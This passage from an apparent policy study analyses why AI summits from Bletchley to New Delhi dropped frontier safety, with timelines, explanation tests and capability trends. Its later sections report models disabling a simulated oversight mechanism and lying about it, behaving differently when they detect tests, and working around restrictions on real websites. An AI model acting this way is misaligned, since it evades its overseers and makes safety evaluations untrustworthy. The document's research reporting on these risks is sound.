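Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

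Washington held the talks without giving up its opposition to global control of AI. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and two days before the talks became public he had told the UN that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match. The American government seems willing to discuss specific dangers with China, the one country that could threaten its lead, while refusing to discuss them with all countries together.

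### Which functions found a new home?

The Bletchley and Seoul summits had taken on five jobs connected with frontier safety.

| Function | What the summits had started | Where the work was in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | A scientific report on frontier AI | The same report, and the UN panel | New home |
| Model testing | A plan for governments to help test models before release | National institutes, the network and the European Commission | Split |
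| Risk thresholds | An ambition to develop shared thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Company pledges | Published frameworks, and a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous | EU and state laws; G7 reporting | New home, for developers those laws cover |
| Talks that include China | One discussion of frontier risk among 28 countries | US–China talks and the UN Global Dialogue | Split |

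Shared science has had the fewest problems of the five, and it never really left the summits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* continues the work that governments commissioned at Bletchley, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The UN panel is a second forum for the subject, with wider membership, and Bengio leads both.

Company pledges are stronger than they were at Seoul, because laws in some places now let regulators punish companies for ignoring certain pledges. But a Chinese developer that sells in neither Europe nor the United States has no duties under these laws, and Zhipu's Seoul pledge is still voluntary.

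The clearest loss is the work on shared risk thresholds. No group of governments has jointly stated how much risk is unacceptable. The EU's computing threshold determines which models face the strictest duties, but not when a developer must stop. California's law comes a little closer, since it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the developer chooses the level of capability at which it thinks its model could do this. The same is true under the EU code.

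At Bletchley, the United States and China discussed catastrophic risk in the same room as countries that could suffer a catastrophe but not cause one. That setting was lost when talks that include China split. The two powers now discuss incidents with each other, while all countries can discuss AI in Geneva. The UN might have become a place like Bletchley, but the United States was represented in Geneva only by a White House adviser. China has also set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, joined in July 2026. Some of the experts at the Brookings meeting considered it more about appearances than clear commitments.

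### Did the other forums come first?

This explanation works only if another forum already existed, or was clearly coming, when a host dropped frontier safety. The French commission published its plan for the Paris summit in March 2024. By then the G7 had its code of conduct, EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and a couple of companies had written safety frameworks. The network, the UN panel, the EU code of practice, the American state laws and the US–China talks all came later.

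Even the earlier forums are unlikely to have caused the shift. The G7 code and the negotiations on the AI Act were already under way when 28 countries met at Bletchley, and those governments still wanted a summit on frontier risk. France had also spent the autumn of 2023 trying to keep binding duties for powerful models out of the AI Act, so it would be strange if it had then left the subject to that law out of trust in it. The commission's proposal for a World AI Organization also suggests that it thought the existing bodies were inadequate.

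Testing is an exception. In July 2024 Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted testing to continue through the network of institutes that the leaders at Seoul had proposed two months earlier. In this case the host named another forum before changing the programme, so the explanation is probably right about testing.

This explanation should fit New Delhi better. By February 2026 the EU code, the UN panel and California's law were all in place, so an Indian official could fairly have said that others were now dealing with frontier risk. But Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, instead explained the shift by saying that the worst had not happened. The declaration also gives no sign that safety work had been handed to other forums. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Komaitis found it striking that governments mentioned neither the UN panel nor the Global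 Dialogue, which was then less than five months away. The Paris Statement had at least referred to the panel.

There is also little evidence for the reverse, that governments built the newer forums because the summits had failed. UN members agreed to create their two bodies five months before Paris. The network grew out of the Seoul summit, when the series was still working roughly as Britain intended. The US–China talks resumed after New Delhi, but the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) linked them to increasingly powerful models and the tensions of the race. More capable AI would have given the two governments a reason to talk regardless of what the summits had done.

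### The argument for separate channels

Safety work may be better off in other forums, whether or not it moved there on purpose, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a RUSI commentary just after the Paris summit. He had wanted the series to continue what Bletchley began. In Paris, safety work moved only because the organisers had left it no space. He described how organisations hastily booked hotels around the city for their sessions on security threats and company frameworks, while the scientific report got a back room.

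He nevertheless thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. Covering extreme risks, economic growth, inclusion and present harms in one meeting would confuse problems that are easier to understand separately, set the people who care about each against one another, and produce a text too weak to help with any of them. Frontier safety also needs technical and security experts more than a large audience.

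His other reason was that the United States should find a narrow agreement easier to accept, because rules for a handful of the most advanced models threaten JD Vance's programme less than regulation across the whole economy. He suggested that Britain and the United States start by testing models together and bring in allies later. He also suggested that a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, help by acting as an intermediary with China.

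Events since then have partly proved him right. In New Delhi and at the UN, Washington rejected global governance of AI, but it stayed in the network of institutes and agreed with China on a channel for incidents. Both arrangements are narrow, and neither requires the United States to accept anyone's view on inclusion or climate.

Technical bodies do not include heads of government. An institute can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot ban it, pay for a national defence or offer another country something in return for restraint. It also depends on political support that can disappear. When the Trump administration reportedly asked American companies to stop showing new models to Britain's institute, the remedy was diplomacy rather than more scientific work.

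Leaders can settle things that officials can't, though the New Delhi summit showed that their presence doesn't guarantee results. The US–China channel exists because the two countries' leaders wanted it. Its weakness is that it includes no one else. If a model escapes its developer's control in California or Shanghai, the channel gives the Indian and British governments no right to a warning.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a wider plan to the UN Security Council. According to Roytburg, governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's compliance, and then set up a global alert system. FES, a German political foundation, describes a similar discussion among experts in Geneva about a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. The experts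 had a study of eight powers, including the United States, China, India and the EU, which found common ground on testing models before release. That common ground is encouraging, but the meeting was for experts, so it didn't commit any of the eight powers to anything.

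## Which explanations fit the order of events

All six explanations sound plausible on their own. Process tracing is a way to choose between them. A researcher works out which steps an explanation requires, then checks whether those steps happened in the right order. The method suits this case because four summits are too few for statistical analysis.

### Two tests

In political science, a hoop test checks whether a step that an explanation requires actually happened. If Labour's lack of interest started the move away from frontier safety, Labour must have been in office when the move began. But South Korea held its summit, without "safety" in the title, in May 2024, and Labour didn't win the British election until that July, so the explanation fails for that summit. Passing a hoop test proves little, because many things happen before an event without causing it.

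The other test looks for a telling trace, which only one explanation leads you to expect. In March 2024 the French AI commission published five proposals that correspond closely to the five tracks of the Paris summit eleven months later. A host that built the summit around its own priorities would leave a trace like this. It would be a strange coincidence if pressure from London or Washington had determined the programme. This is called a smoking-gun test, and its logic fits in one line:

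strength of a trace = probability of finding it if the explanation is true ÷ probability of finding it if the explanation is false

The French plan is much more likely to have existed if the explanation is true than if it is false. A speech praising innovation is about as likely either way, because politicians give such speeches anyway. If we can't find a record of a step, that weakens an explanation less than if the step never happened, since governments seldom publish early drafts or records of negotiations.

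### Three outcomes on one timeline

The agenda changed in stages, and a cause that came too late for one stage could still have influenced the next. It helps to separate three outcomes:

- The Paris programme: the new name and themes, in place by July 2024.
- The Paris text and the refusals: the statement of February 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign.
- The New Delhi text: the declaration of February 2026, without "risk" or "safety".

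| Date | Event | Explanation concerned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States restricts chip exports to China | Washington and DeepSeek |
| March–November 2023 | Researchers, investors and trade unions criticise talk of extinction | Criticism |
| June 2023 | Macron promises to "invest like crazy" in AI | European fear |
| October 2023 | G7 issues its code of conduct | Other forums |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | |
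| March 2024 | French commission publishes its plan | Host priorities, European fear, criticism |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit adds innovation and inclusivity | Host priorities |
| Early July 2024 | Labour takes office | British politics |
| **By 19 July 2024** | **Paris programme in place** | |
| September 2024 | Draghi report; UN members agree to create a panel and a dialogue | European fear; other forums |
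| November 2024 | Trump wins the election; network of safety institutes launched | Washington and DeepSeek; other forums |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | Washington and DeepSeek |
| **10–11 February 2025** | **Paris text and the refusals** | |
| July 2025–January 2026 | EU code of practice, UN panel and California's law | Other forums |
| **February 2026** | **New Delhi text** | |

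The next table compares each explanation with each outcome.

| Explanation | Paris programme | Paris text and refusals | New Delhi text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host priorities | Strong | Strong for the text, weak for the refusals | Strong for the subject, less so for single words |
| European fear of falling behind | Probable, as a reason for France's priorities | Explains the investment announcements | Weak |
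| British politics | Too late | Unclear | Possible, for Britain's silence |
| Washington and DeepSeek | Too late | Strong for the American refusal | Possible, for some of the wording |
| Criticism of existential-risk talk | Probable, through the French commission | Adds little | Weak |
| Other forums | Testing only | Weak | In time, but without a trace |

### The Paris programme

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, explained the summit's new name in a podcast more than three months before Trump won the presidency and six months before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event could have caused the change. The French might have anticipated a Trump victory, but their plan dated from March 2024, eight months before the election.

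Labour had been in office for only two weeks at the time of the podcast, so British politics can at most help explain why the programme survived. Draghi's report also came too late to explain the shift, although the fear he described was much older.

The remaining explanations are host priorities, European fear and the critics, which are hard to separate because the French commission combined all three. Its members wanted a stronger French industry and considered extinction hypothetical, and one of its chairs then ran the summit. Fear and criticism are probably best treated as reasons for France's priorities, through which they influenced the summit.

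### The Paris text and the two refusals

The text and the refusals need separate explanations, since the host wrote most of the text but wanted everyone to sign it.

French officials probably did not leave existential risk out of the 30 January draft to please the new American president. They had known since November who he would be, so they had time to make the change for him, but officials trying to win an American signature would also have cut the language on inclusivity, sustainability and the UN.

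The American refusal fits the change of president well. Biden's government had endorsed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul, and Trump's government had publicly rejected much of the thinking behind the French text. DeepSeek is not needed to explain the refusal, though it made the idea of a race more persuasive.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is the least well explained event of the series, because its stated reasons applied equally to the New Delhi text, which it later signed. If Britain was following the United States, it must have known or guessed the American decision beforehand. This is plausible, but no document shows that the decision influenced Britain.

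### The New Delhi text

India's priorities fit the summit's subject very well, because the government announced its principles and working groups in advance. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* says that earlier summits "reflected the character of their hosts" and sums up New Delhi as "development and inclusion". That describes the programme, but India's priorities fit the declaration's wording less closely. The declaration leaves out "inclusive", India's own slogan, so India probably did not control every word.

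American pressure, or India's wish to avoid it, better explains the loss of "inclusive". Both explanations predict the loss of "risk" and "safety", so the final text is not enough to choose between them, but an early Indian draft would be. If that draft contained "safety" and the word disappeared after comments from Washington, that would be good evidence of American pressure. If the first draft already lacked the word, India probably made the choice itself.

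The timing here fits the explanation that safety work had moved elsewhere. But if that explanation were right, we would also expect the declaration to refer to the new bodies, and it does not mention the UN panel.

### Causes that worked together

Some outcomes needed two causes. The American refusal to sign the French text, for example, required both a change of government in Washington and France's insistence on language the new government disliked. Biden's officials would probably have signed that text, and Trump's officials might have signed a different one, as they did in New Delhi.

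If the hosts' interests explained the shift, hosts with different interests should have moved the agenda in different directions, yet it kept moving away from frontier safety. The way governments choose hosts may partly explain this. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) consists of internal papers from 2025 by the Swiss departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs. According to these papers, there is no formal procedure for choosing a host. The previous, current and next hosts form a loose group of three, and the current host helps decide who follows.

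Switzerland therefore courted India for more than a year. Its officials had been in close contact with the organisers since December 2024, took on a co-chair's role in the working groups, and budgeted 80,000 francs for a stand and an event in New Delhi. They knew that other countries also wanted to host the 2027 summit.

A candidate to host the next summit has little reason to criticise the current host's agenda. On 20 February 2026, the day after Switzerland announced that it would host, its ambassador Thomas Schneider told the summit that his country "very much welcomes and supports" its focus (Schneider 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). India had been in a similar position when it co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own. After France changed the agenda, this way of choosing hosts probably made a return to the Bletchley agenda less likely. This is an inference, because the Swiss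 papers contain no sign that India demanded support for its themes.

Documents that officials write for their own government are better evidence of how governments see the summits than speeches to guests. In one, the Swiss departments responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) wrote that the Paris summit had concentrated on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as an innovative technology centre. They planned to present Switzerland in much the same way.

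### What if Harris had won?

The Paris programme was already in place before the American election in November 2024, so it would have been the same if Kamala Harris had won.

If Harris had won the 2024 election, the United States and Britain would probably not have refused to sign the Paris statement. She had represented the United States at Bletchley Park as vice president, and a government that continued Biden's policy would have had few objections to the word "inclusive" or the references to the UN. Britain seems unlikely to have refused alone.

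It is less clear whether the Paris text would have mentioned severe risks. Harris's officials might have asked for a sentence about them, and France would have had reason to agree so that everyone would sign. But Biden's government had also accepted the Seoul leaders' declaration, which had much weaker language on risk. DeepSeek would still have released R1, and the competition for data centres would have continued. In New Delhi, the word "inclusive" would probably have stayed, and perhaps "safety" as well. The election seems to have changed who signed more than what the summits were about.

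### What if another country had followed Seoul?

Replacing France as host takes a larger change to history, because participants at Bletchley already expected it to host. If Canada had hosted instead, its government would not have had the French commission's plan to carry out, and Canada belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. The risk thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul to work on would probably have had their own track, with officials preparing proposals for it.

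A Canadian summit would still have been broader than Bletchley, since the Seoul leaders had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. It would also have faced Trump's new government, so the Canadians would have had to choose between a clear text on severe risks without US support and a vague one that the United States would sign. The choice of host mattered a great deal for the programme, but even a host committed to safety might have ended up with a weak declaration.

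If Canada had hosted in 2025, it might also have favoured a different host for 2026. That could have changed the 2026 summit more than anything in the 2025 text. But India, with its large technology industry, would have been a strong candidate whoever hosted in 2025.

### Switzerland's plans for June 2027

The Geneva summit of 21 and 22 June 2027 offers a fairer test of these explanations than past summits, because we can write down their predictions before it happens. Switzerland wanted to host before it had chosen a subject. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, first expressed interest at the Bletchley Park summit, where the subject was catastrophic risk. In December 2025 the Swiss communications and foreign affairs departments (UVEK and EDA) still thought it too early to choose themes, because AI was developing so quickly that any themes would probably be out of date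 within months.

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council set two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate to coordinate the preparations. Rösti's department leads the work within the administration.

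The Swiss summit's main event will cost about 6 million francs. Sponsors will pay part of this, but the Swiss Federal Council says they will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. Britain spent about 43 million francs on its summit and France about 11 million, by Swiss estimates. To save money, the departments proposed in 2025 to invite ministers instead of heads of government, whose security and protocol would have cost several million more. Inviting ministers need not weaken the result, since at Seoul the ministers adopted a stronger text on risk than the leaders did.

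The word "safe" is back in the second priority, but it describes the use of AI, whereas the Bletchley governments were concerned with what the models themselves might be able to do. If the Geneva declaration repeats the August wording, a word count would show safety returning even if no sentence dealt with frontier models.

Rösti's speeches also support this explanation. On 6 July he told the UN Global Dialogue that governments must recognise threats such as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Two days later he called for international regulation of AI, but as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In September he said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat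 Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

The official preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, have so far covered similar topics. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announces a conference on 10 November about the dependence of smaller countries on American and Chinese AI. Indian and Swiss participants met in Bengaluru to discuss data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power, according to the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage* (2026).

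### Pressure after the autumn's incidents

The August priorities came before most of the alarm about AI in autumn 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and reports of AI agents attacking government systems drew attention to severe risks. In September, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of highly capable AI (Reich 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*). Members of the Swiss National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, then demanded that the Geneva summit focus on global AI risks. They came from all the parliamentary groups (Schurter 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). The incidents may have prompted their demand, but the timing alone does not prove it.

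The government has made few concessions. In November it rejected a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Twelve days later, National Council member Gerhard Andrey wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

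Switzerland could still change course without admitting it, since its Federal Office of Communications says the framework should remain "sufficiently open to accommodate developments" in the field.

### What each explanation predicts

The Swiss president named the United Arab Emirates as host of the 2028 summit when he announced the Geneva summit, but little else about it is public. Emirati investors promised up to half of the investment France announced in 2025, and an Emirati fund is a partner in the American Stargate project. If the summit followed the host's interests, it would therefore probably be about capital and data centres. The Emirates may also want a lasting institution, since UVEK and EDA noted that Gulf countries were trying to gain influence over digital governance by attracting international organisations.

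| Explanation | Geneva, 2027 | United Arab Emirates, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Host priorities | A text built on the August priorities, with severe risks at most in passing | A new theme that suits a large investor in AI |
| European fear of falling behind | Investment pledges and talk of dependence on foreign models | Pledges, but less talk of dependence |
| British politics | Britain, again interested in frontier safety, asks for a passage on severe risks | The same, if Britain is still interested |
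| Washington and DeepSeek | No binding rules or new global body; severe risks only in terms that Washington accepts | The same, as Trump will still be president |
| Criticism of existential-risk talk | Specific dangers such as cyberattacks, but no mention of extinction | The same |
| Other forums | Severe risks left to the UN panel and the network of institutes, with a reference to both | The same |

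Several explanations could fit the same outcome. A declaration about trustworthy use that leaves out frontier models would fit the explanation based on the host's priorities, but Washington might have wanted the same text. The drafts would be better evidence than the final version, as they were for Paris.

A strong passage on severe risks would be more informative, because the Swiss did not plan one in August. If Britain or the 22 leaders insisted on it against Swiss wishes, the host would have less control over the agenda than the earlier summits suggest. If the Swiss organisers proposed it after the autumn's incidents, the host would still have set the agenda, but the incidents would have changed its plans.

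The Emirati summit in 2028 would help distinguish between these explanations. If the passage disappears again while the danger and the American government remain the same, the change of host is the most likely reason. If the passage stays in under a host with such different interests, the cause is probably something the host doesn't control.

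## Growing evidence of risk and shrinking attention to it

None of the explanations so far depends on AI having become less dangerous. Several critics of the later summits think it became more dangerous, and that governments stopped discussing severe risks with each other just as the evidence for those risks was getting stronger. IAPS contrasted the mild declaration in New Delhi with what executives said at the same summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that human-level AI could arrive within five years, sooner than he had estimated a year earlier.

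Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley and nominated experts to advise on it. That makes it better evidence than forecasts by people who sell AI, which are weak evidence. Governments had a new edition of the report at each of the next three summits.

### What the three editions found

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) set out the interim findings of 75 experts in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the New Delhi summit opened.

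| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | AI could find and exploit some weaknesses on its own | Strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI |
| Biological misuse | No strong evidence that current AI posed this risk | Growing evidence that AI lowered some barriers; practical effect unclear | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices |
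| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current AI lacked the necessary abilities | Same consensus, with modest advances in relevant abilities | Still lacking, but early signs in laboratory tests |

The conclusions about cyberattacks changed the most. In January 2025 the experts reported that AI systems had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, though only with human help. A year later Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI system working alone had found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers of a competition had planted in real software. They also cited a developer's report that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work of breaking into computer systems. However, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Performance was also uneven. One system placed in the top 3 percent in a hacking contest for high school students but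 solved nothing in a professional one.

AI models' results on tests related to biological weapons improved faster than researchers could interpret them. Bengio cited tests in which evaluators rated plans by OpenAI's o1 model above those of experts with doctorates 72 percent of the time. OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium", but it had not tested whether the model helped novices. By 2026 a later model, o3, had outperformed 94 percent of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures.

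Someone with a good plan still has a lot to do before they have a weapon. Researchers measure how much AI helps in practice through "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The participants do harmless tasks that resemble making a weapon, because the real task would be illegal. Early studies found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues cited a newer one that found a substantial effect, but thought larger studies were needed to confirm it.

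The experts' views changed least on loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. All three editions concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause this, and that experts disagreed widely about the future. The 2026 edition added laboratory evidence: when researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But models still could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks.

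The experts also became less confident in the tests. By 2026 models more often detected that they were being tested, and some then behaved differently. A good safety test result was therefore less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

Each edition was also slightly out of date when published. The experts finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note warning readers that AI had gained abilities since the risk assessments were written.

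### How METR measures time horizons

The report's findings are hard to quantify. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, does have a single-number measure, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

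probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. A model with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the professionals who set its task times to new employees or freelancers who lack background knowledge, and its tasks are tidier than most real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also questions how realistic the tasks are.

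Still, Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition of the report states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's main figures are much higher because they require success only half the time.

### The two series side by side

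The next table shows the rate of words beginning with "risk" in each leaders' declaration, as counted earlier, and the time horizon of a leading model. METR (2026) published the horizon estimates on 29 January 2026, and the ranges are its margins of error.

| Summit | "Risk" words per 1,000 | Model | Time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15.9 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
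| Seoul, May 2024 | 5.9 | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 1.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | About 3–12 hours |

Between the first summit and the fourth, the time horizon grew about ninetyfold, while risk language disappeared from the declarations. The Paris row slightly overstates what was available because it uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about two weeks after that summit. Using the Seoul ministers' statement, at 12.4, would place the fall in risk language later.

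The contrast is real, but four dates can't establish a correlation. Four values shuffled at random would come out in perfect order one time in 24, and these values are not random. Almost everything to do with AI grew between 2023 and 2026, including investment, the number of users and the size of the summits. Any of those would show the same pattern when compared with the falling rate of risk words.

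The growing risk and the shrinking attention to it may be linked by a cause other than neglect. The abilities that make a model more dangerous also make it more valuable. A government that saw AI becoming far more useful had a stronger reason to want data centres, and therefore to hold a summit about investment.

Governments also could not have seen this table at the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), so the values for the first three summits are retrospective. Only the delegates in New Delhi could have looked up a time horizon before they met. On 20 February 2026, the day before that summit closed, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

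Capability is also different from risk. A model that can write complex software could help a hospital or a criminal, and the harm depends on who can use it, what safeguards its developer adds and how well potential victims defend themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and access to something important, such as a power grid. Time horizons measure only some of those abilities, and they don't measure the tendency or the access.

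The contents of the safety reports are therefore the better evidence that danger grew. They support a narrower claim than the table suggests, because only the evidence on cyberattacks became strong.

### How the summits received the report

The interim edition was part of the official proceedings at Seoul. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, mentioned in a foreword the possibility of autonomous systems "exceeding human control".

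The French government also endorsed the next edition, at least formally. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, her British counterpart, wrote in a joint foreword that they expected the report to lay the foundation for important discussions in Paris and that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a commentary for RUSI that the organisers then relegated discussion of the report to a back room, and that they had "not so much deprioritised as excised" the subject of risk. This is the account of one participant, who was plainly disappointed and later served as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, but it fits the wording of the Paris Statement.

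Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, was less gloomy. She told Axios she was confident that important safety discussions were taking place, even if the official results showed no tangible progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, saying that AI's risks should be a central feature of the next summit.

The Indian and British governments both welcomed the new edition of the International AI Safety Report. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in its foreword that the organisers would showcase it in New Delhi, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said the report's findings would "inform discussions" there. Neither statement shows that ministers discussed it. The summit's declaration does not name the report or use the word "safety".

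In the 2026 edition, the experts also stopped covering bias, privacy, copyright and the environment and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel. This brought the report closer to the Bletchley agenda while the summits were moving away from it.

The advisory panel also changed. Thirty countries nominated members for the first full edition of the report, and 29 did so for the second. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, was the only country to drop out.

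### After New Delhi

Less than two months after the summit, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

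METR had trouble measuring an early version of Mythos. When it added the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

Developers' assurances did not always stand up to outside review either. On the same day, METR (2026) published a critique of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had based part of its case about the risks from automated AI research on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

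Evidence from outside the laboratory came in October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. METR investigated AI agents' behavior in a separate hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

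The October incidents are evidence that models sometimes ignore limits even outside staged experiments, which the experts could not say with much confidence in February. They were not losses of control in the safety report's sense, because Anthropic could still cut off the model's access.

In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Governments that rely on published evidence will therefore see less of it about how much AI is speeding up AI research, which may be the question that matters most.

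Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in its original paper.

The governments that met in February 2026 could not have known any of this, so it cannot count against them. But it makes their silence look riskier in hindsight, and the governments that meet in Geneva in 2027 will find it harder to say that the evidence is thin.

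### Did governments ignore the evidence?

The bluntest reading is that governments ignored the evidence, in which case a stronger report would not have changed the declarations. The back room in Paris supports this reading, but the governments did have people who knew the material. Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI, and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian professor, both sat on the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition. The declarations may have been written by other people who did not know the evidence. The briefing papers that ministers took to Paris and New Delhi would help to settle this. If the papers left out the report's findings, the people who knew about the danger did not reach the negotiators.

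Ministers may instead have read the evidence and judged the risks manageable, which is a reasonable position. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several added safeguards to new models before anyone had proved that the models were dangerous. The experts' report made no policy recommendations, so a minister could accept all its findings and still see no need to mention the risks in a declaration. Abhishek Singh, one of the New Delhi summit's lead organisers, came close to this view when he said that the worst had not come true.

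A government that judges a risk manageable should be able to say what would make it unmanageable, but governments had never agreed on the risk thresholds they promised at Seoul to work on. National risk assessments from 2025 and early 2026 would be the best evidence of whether they made such a judgment. The declarations' silence about AI-assisted attacks would look like a decision if officials had weighed the danger and recorded why existing safeguards were enough. Without such an assessment, it would seem more likely that governments were only hoping the safeguards would be enough.

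The evidence may also have been too uncertain in February 2025. Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may be too late. Some of the experts thought the gravest risks were decades away, and others thought they could arrive within a few years. A cautious diplomat could reasonably have kept such a disputed subject out of a text that needed everyone's consent. Records of the Paris negotiations would show whether any delegation gave this reason.

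This reading is most convincing for the French programme, which was in place by July 2024. Only the interim edition was available then, and its findings on all three dangers were fairly reassuring. The reading is less convincing for the Paris Statement. The experts had noted clear advances by the time governments endorsed the statement, and uncertainty about a grave risk is as much a reason to mention the risk as to leave it out.

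Doubt about the evidence explains New Delhi least well. If doubt had kept governments quiet in Paris, they should have said more a year later, when the evidence on cyberattacks was much firmer, but they said less. The evidence on loss of control was still thin, and governments may have needed to see real incidents. Andy Burnham and 22 other leaders did call for stronger international action in the autumn of 2026, after such incidents had made the news. But this doesn't explain the silence on cyberattacks, of which there were already documented cases.

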